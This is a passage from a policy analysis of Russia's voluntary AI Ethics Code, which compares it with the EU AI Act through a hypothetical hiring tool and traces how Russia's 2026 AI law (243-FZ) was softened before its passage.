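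Interviews are a good way to learn about motives, which official documents rarely reveal, but officials may describe a concession as a plan they had all along, and people who lost the argument may exaggerate the power of those who won. The publication date of *The limitation of ethics-based approaches* matters more. The paper appeared on 13 December 2022, less than seven months after the signatories created the Commission, so it is very weak evidence about what the Commission has done with voluntary ethics, though it is strong evidence about why Russia chose them.

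### Self-regulation, co-regulation or capture

The main argument for calling the Commission self-regulation is that the signatories' own employees vote and the government's observer does not. Speakers at the July 2024 meeting made a further argument, describing the AI Alliance as a platform for dialogue between business and government where market participants could find common approaches to regulation, the Alliance reported. This is a fair description of what the Alliance does, but it weakens the case for self-regulation, because an industry that develops its rules in dialogue with the government is already some way towards co-regulation.

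*Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (Maslova, Samoylovaskaya and colleagues, 2024) gives the state a larger part. Its subtitle refers to the "eclecticism" of approaches and actors in Russian AI regulation, yet it treats the state as the main actor responsible for citizens' rights and interests, much as the EU's institutions are in Europe. The article covers AI regulation as a whole, where few would dispute the state's leading role, but the state doesn't necessarily lead in every part of it. The article may also be too early to take account of the Commission's work, since Neznamov and colleagues cite it with a date of 2022.

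Neznamov and colleagues prefer the term "hybrid" for Russia's mixture of laws, technical standards and ethics. They also report that the AI Alliance, the industry's association, drafted the government's new framework for AI regulation up to 2030, using proposals from industry organisations. Since a government body also helped to write the industry's code, there is good evidence of co-regulation in the writing of rules. There is much less evidence of it in monitoring and enforcement, because that evidence would have to come from the Supervisory Board, which has left almost no public record.

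Capture by large firms is a stronger charge than influence. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a US study based on 17 expert interviews, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define regulatory capture as industry influence that leads to policy that harms the public interest. Papyshev and Yarime's interviews are strong evidence of such influence. It is harder to establish whether the public is worse off, because that depends on what the deleted measures would have achieved and how much Russian users have gained from faster development.

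The idea of capture also assumes that the regulator and the company are separate. Ignatov and Kerimi describe the main companies in Russia's AI market as state-influenced, and the state owns a majority of Sberbank. When Sberbank argues for light regulation, it may be lobbying the government or expressing a view that much of the government already holds. The 2026 AI bill was softened after business leaders objected, including the bank chiefs quoted by Interfax (2026), but this fits either interpretation.

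Capture therefore describes Russian AI policy in general more plausibly than it describes the Commission, which has so little power that a company would gain little by capturing it. The largest companies also have better ways to reach the state. In February 2026 Vladimir Putin created a separate presidential commission on AI to coordinate federal agencies, regional governments and the central bank and to "neutralize" the technology's main risks and threats. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister and his ex-bodyguard* (2026) lists the head of the FSB, several ministers, Sberbank's chief executive Herman Gref and the former Yandex executive Tigran Khudaverdyan among the members. Chernyshenko became the presidential commission's co-chair in November 2026, according to the state news outlet Vesti (2026).

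## How does the Code compare with binding law in the EU and in Russia?

The EU's AI Act binds companies whether or not they agree with it, and public authorities can inspect and fine them. Russia now has an AI law too, but it mainly supports domestic developers of large models. Compliance remains voluntary on most of the subjects the Code covers.

### The Code beside the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as building facial recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet. It permits high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and border control, subject to a long list of conditions. For chatbots and deepfakes, it mostly requires disclosure, and it imposes few obligations on most other software.

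| | AI Ethics Code | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Recommendations | Directly applicable law in every member state |
| Who is bound | Nobody by law; signatories declare that they will follow it | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU, including foreign suppliers |
| Risk categories | No list of banned or high-risk uses | Banned, high-risk, disclosure only, and the rest |
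| Outside checks | Encouraged "in special cases" | Public authorities can demand documents and test systems; some systems need outside assessment before sale |
| Heaviest penalty | Expulsion | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches |
| Remedies for individuals | A web form, with no right to a decision | A complaint to an authority and, for some decisions, an explanation; no compensation under the Act itself |

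For large companies, the cap on a fine is the higher of the two figures.

Much of the Act doesn't apply yet. The original bans took effect in February 2025 and the main disclosure duties in August 2026. The high-risk duties were also due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). For now, a European company with a high-risk system is under less pressure from the Act than the table suggests.

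The Code and the EU's AI Act partly agree on disclosure. The Act doesn't require a company to tell people they are dealing with AI when this is obvious, and the Russian Commission cites such cases as one reason to oppose a universal duty to disclose. When it isn't obvious, a European company must tell people or risk a fine, while a Russian signatory can decide whether to tell them.

The AI Act's military exemption also covers systems used exclusively for national security, a term that governments can interpret very broadly. But the Act does apply to the police. It bans them from using live facial recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a listed serious crime. Even then, they normally need authorisation from a court or an independent authority.

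Under these rules, the Moscow police could not have used live recognition to find Nikolay Glukhin in the metro, since a solo demonstration without notice is not on the list of crimes. The Act does not ban identifying someone from old pictures, but it treats such searches as high-risk and will restrict them from December 2027. Each member state also decides how far its own public authorities can be fined. The protection therefore has gaps, but the Code's Commission cannot consider police conduct at all.

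### A hiring tool under both regimes

Suppose a software firm with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion sells a tool that ranks job applications. The tool was trained on past hiring decisions and marks down applicants over 50, although nobody at the firm intended this.

In the EU the hiring tool is high-risk because the Act lists systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Before selling it, the firm must assess the risks, examine the training data for bias and take steps to correct it, write technical documentation, and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. The firm then declares that the tool complies and enters it in an EU database. No outside body has to approve the tool, so at this stage the firm checks itself, much as a signatory to the Code would.

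The employer must also have a competent person oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool.

A rejected applicant could complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The authority can demand the firm's documentation, test the tool and, if that is not enough, ask for the source code. It can then order the firm to fix the tool or take it off the market. National equality bodies may also request the documentation.

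The maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. On a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. The 7 per cent rate, which would raise it to €140 million, does not apply because ranking applicants is not a banned practice. Misleading the authority is a separate offence with a maximum fine of 1 per cent of turnover, or €20 million.

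The €60 million fine could not be imposed before 2 December 2027. A tool already on the market by then is exempt from the AI Act's new high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. The applicant would receive none of the fine. They would normally claim compensation from the employer, under an EU directive of 2000 that already bans unjustified age discrimination in employment.

In Russia, the Code applies to the firm only if it has signed. Under the relevant clause, a signatory should verify that its algorithms do not "intentionally" discriminate, and the discrimination in this case was unintentional. The applicant can complain to the Commission, which might decline the case because Russian law already regulates age discrimination. The Commission cannot impose fines, and the most severe penalty is expulsion.

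The applicant does have rights under binding Russian law. The Labour Code prohibits age discrimination, and a rejected applicant can demand written reasons within seven working days and can go to court. A prosecutor can seek an administrative fine of up to 100,000 roubles, roughly €1,000, against a company that discriminates. The personal data law restricts decisions that software makes alone, unless the person has agreed in writing.

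These rules mostly concern the employer, so comparing €1,000 with €60 million would exaggerate the difference. No one in Russia has the job of examining the tool. A court may compensate one applicant while the firm keeps selling the same software to other employers.

### What a legal anchor adds

The EU also uses voluntary codes, including its July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots. Independent experts drafted it with input from companies, researchers and civil society groups, in a process run by the European Commission's AI Office. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

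But each chapter explains how to meet duties that the AI Act imposes anyway. Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the Code of Practice can use it to show that they comply, while those that refuse must show it by other means. Meta refused to sign in 2025 but has the same duties as the companies that signed.

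Signing the Code of Practice therefore saves a company the trouble of proving compliance in its own way, which signing the Russian Code can't do. Breaking a promise in the Code of Practice is not itself an offence, but it gives the AI Office a reason to look more closely at the company. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, and it must take commitments under the Code of Practice into account when it sets the amount.

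A company that leaves Russia's Code is no longer subject to its recommendations. Parliament could change this without making the Code law, by enacting a few short duties, such as testing for discrimination, and letting companies meet them by following the Commission's guidance. The Commission would then be interpreting legal obligations, where it now makes only voluntary recommendations.

### How Russia's AI law became milder

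For a few months in 2026 Russia seemed likely to enact duties of that kind. On 18 March the Ministry of Digital Development published a bill on the principles of state regulation of AI and invited comments until 15 April, according to KKMP's *Минцифры представило законопроект о регулировании искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026). The bill gave separate duties to the developer of a model, the operator of a system, the owner of a service and the user. KKMP explained that a company that merely built its own product on somebody else's model would count as an operator. Our hiring firm would therefore have had duties under the bill.

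Little of the earlier draft survived. According to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the drafters removed a ban on cross-border AI solutions, a category of "trusted" models, the provisions on liability, and rules on copyright in works made by AI. Mandatory labelling of AI-generated content became optional. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) notes that the law's scope narrowed from the whole AI market to large foundation models. Its title changed from the principles of regulation to "supporting the development" of AI.

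Business leaders had objected to the stricter text, and the outcome fits the idea of a regulatory gift. But Denuo reports that the presidential council on civil legislation also criticised the first version, finding that parts of it contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. Its objections probably explain the loss of the copyright rules better than lobbying does, though they don't obviously explain why labelling became optional.

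The rewritten bill reached the State Duma, the lower house, on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Russia* (2026), and passed its third reading thirteen days later. The upper house approved it on 17 July. It was published with the president's signature on 26 July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), and became Federal Law 243-FZ.

### What the law contains

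The law has 13 articles and leaves most details to the government. It covers models that have at least one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), can perform many different tasks, and can serve as a basis for other software. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) gives YandexGPT, Sberbank's GigaChat and ChatGPT as examples. According to Denuo, the law does not cover specialised systems, including computer vision and website recommendation engines. It would not cover a purpose-built hiring tool either.

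Under the Russian law, a system's size and versatility come first, which is nearly the reverse of the EU's method. The AI Act has rules for large general models, but its high-risk category depends on what a system is for, so it covers a small program that rejects job applicants but not a large one that writes birthday greetings.

The law's main purpose is to create two privileged kinds of model. A Russian-controlled company must carry out every stage of a "sovereign" model's development and be able to reproduce it in full. A "national" model may contain foreign components under an open licence, including Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Both kinds must process requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and must pass a check against Russian legislation and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

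In return, the developers get state support and may train on lawfully obtained or openly available works without infringing copyright. The government may also reserve some uses for these models. SecurityLab's *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»* (2026) matched Sberbank to the sovereign status and Yandex to the national one before the bill passed. This partly supports Natalya Kasperskaya's complaint about a monopoly, though any Russian company that meets the conditions can apply.

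The duties are modest. Developers of sovereign and national models must take security measures, set operating rules and keep technical documentation. Anyone who offers a large model must tell users who owns the results. Social platforms with over 500,000 Russian users a day must let people label AI-generated content, but labeling is optional.

None of the law-firm summaries mentions a fine. A summary on the technology forum LINUX.ORG.RU (2026) describes Article 11 as a general liability clause whose details other laws would have to supply. Depending on the government's rules, a developer that did not comply might lose its status and the support that comes with it. For Sberbank, that loss could matter more than a fine of the usual Russian size.

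The version of the bill passed at first reading allowed federal laws or presidential decrees to set special rules on defence, state security, police investigations and public order, according to the Moskva news agency's *Госдума одобрила законопроект о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026). Neither Denuo nor Pepeliaev Group lists this provision among the deletions, so it probably survived. Unlike the AI Act's exemption, it also covers ordinary policing.

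### What remains for the Code

The Code applies only where legislation doesn't, so the March bill would have replaced a good part of it, while the July law replaces very little. The Code still covers discrimination, human oversight, explanations to users, and every specialised system, unless another law deals with them.

Firm.One's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026) reports that one of the law's support measures lets developers of sovereign and national models help draft "ethical rules" for the use of AI and prepare proposals on state policy. The AI Alliance's members already did both, but a statute now treats writing the rules as a benefit for the companies they will apply to, with nothing comparable for users. Firm.One's account of the provision does not mention the Commission or any duty to follow the rules.

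The state controls the only ethical test with real consequences. A model that fails its check on "traditional values" can't qualify as sovereign or national, even if the developer has signed the Code. Officials were still writing the rules for this check in October 2026, according to forum remarks by Tatyana Matveeva, head of the presidential department for communications technology, reported in Samusenko's *Разрабатываются подзаконные акты о духовных ценностях в искусственном интеллекте* (2026). If officials accepted adherence to the Code as evidence for the check, the Code would gain a basis in law, although its principles are rather different from "traditional values".

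Most of the law took effect on 1 September 2026. The provisions on labelling, the two statuses and the government's power to require Russian models take effect on 1 March 2027. Systems already operating with other large models by that date may continue until 1 September 2032, provided their data stay in Russia.

The implementing rules are still drafts. Officials discussed them with leading technology companies in August, according to Bevza's *На площадке АНО "Цифровая экономика" обсудили подзаконные акты по ИИ* (2026). On 27 November, CNews's *Минцифры предложило правила для развития ИИ в России* (2026) reported that the ministry had published a package for public discussion, again prepared with the industry. The industry is therefore helping to draft binding rules, a form of co-regulation that does not require the Commission.

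The government has yet to decide the hardest question, which is where Russian models will become compulsory. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko stressed in September that the law contains no bans, Vesti reported. But the ministry wants to require sovereign or national models in education, healthcare, public administration and critical infrastructure, with some exceptions, according to SecurityLab's *Российский ИИ по обязанности* (2026). The government seems much more willing to impose binding rules on AI to achieve technological independence than to protect job applicants.

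### The case for waiting

There are good arguments for soft law at an early stage. In *Принципы разработки технологий искусственного интеллекта и их правовое закрепление в России и за рубежом*, Yulia Kharitonova, who heads a centre for research on AI law at Moscow State University, considers it premature to fix AI principles in legislation while the technology is growing so rapidly. A principle in a statute is hard to revise, and courts may have to apply it to systems its drafters did not foresee.

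Valentin Malykh, who leads language-model development at an MTS subsidiary, makes a similar point about speed in *Закон для нейросети* (Bobrov, 2026). He says new leading models now appear every week, while the last Duma spent about half a year on an average bill. The article, published in the government's newspaper, adds that heavy requirements could entrench the largest companies, because small developers can't afford the tests and lawyers. The EU's postponement gives these concerns some support, since the technical standards that companies need to meet the high-risk duties were not ready in time.

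Still, the argument is weaker than its supporters would like. The Duma passed the 2026 law in only thirteen days, so parliament can move quickly when the government wants it to. Kharitonova objects to general principles, and the 2026 law contains some of these but omits the more concrete duties in the March bill. The fintech founder Denis Astafyev, one of the businessmen in Bobrov's article, asked for monitoring, records of failures and human review in high-risk fields such as medicine but not for greeting-card generators, which is roughly how the AI Act works.

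A draft by Russian experts on the safe use of AI, published in October, would create a register of trusted systems, let people refuse to deal with AI in certain cases, and require a human to review significant decisions. Its future is uncertain, but it would turn several of the Code's recommendations into rights.

The AI Alliance's claim that soft regulation lets the industry grow faster is harder to assess. The best evidence comes from surveys cited by Neznamov and colleagues, in which fewer developers named regulation as a major obstacle in 2023 than in 2021. This shows that developers felt less constrained, but not that the industry grew faster. The sandboxes, which are based on a binding law, may also explain more of the change than the Code does. Nobody seems to have compared signatories with similar companies that did not sign.

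Comparisons between countries don't settle whether binding rules hold back AI development either. Russia's AI sector hasn't grown under soft law alone, since the country also has binding laws and technical standards. China is an awkward case for the Alliance. It has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, and Sberbank's Alexander Vedyakhin named it alongside the EU as a place with too many obstacles. Yet Russian companies now build on open models made by Chinese developers, and according to SecurityLab, large Russian businesses point out that free open models sometimes outperform domestic ones. Sanctions, access to chips and market size probably explain more of the gap between the two countries than regulation does. But if binding rules seriously damaged AI development, we would expect to see that damage in China.
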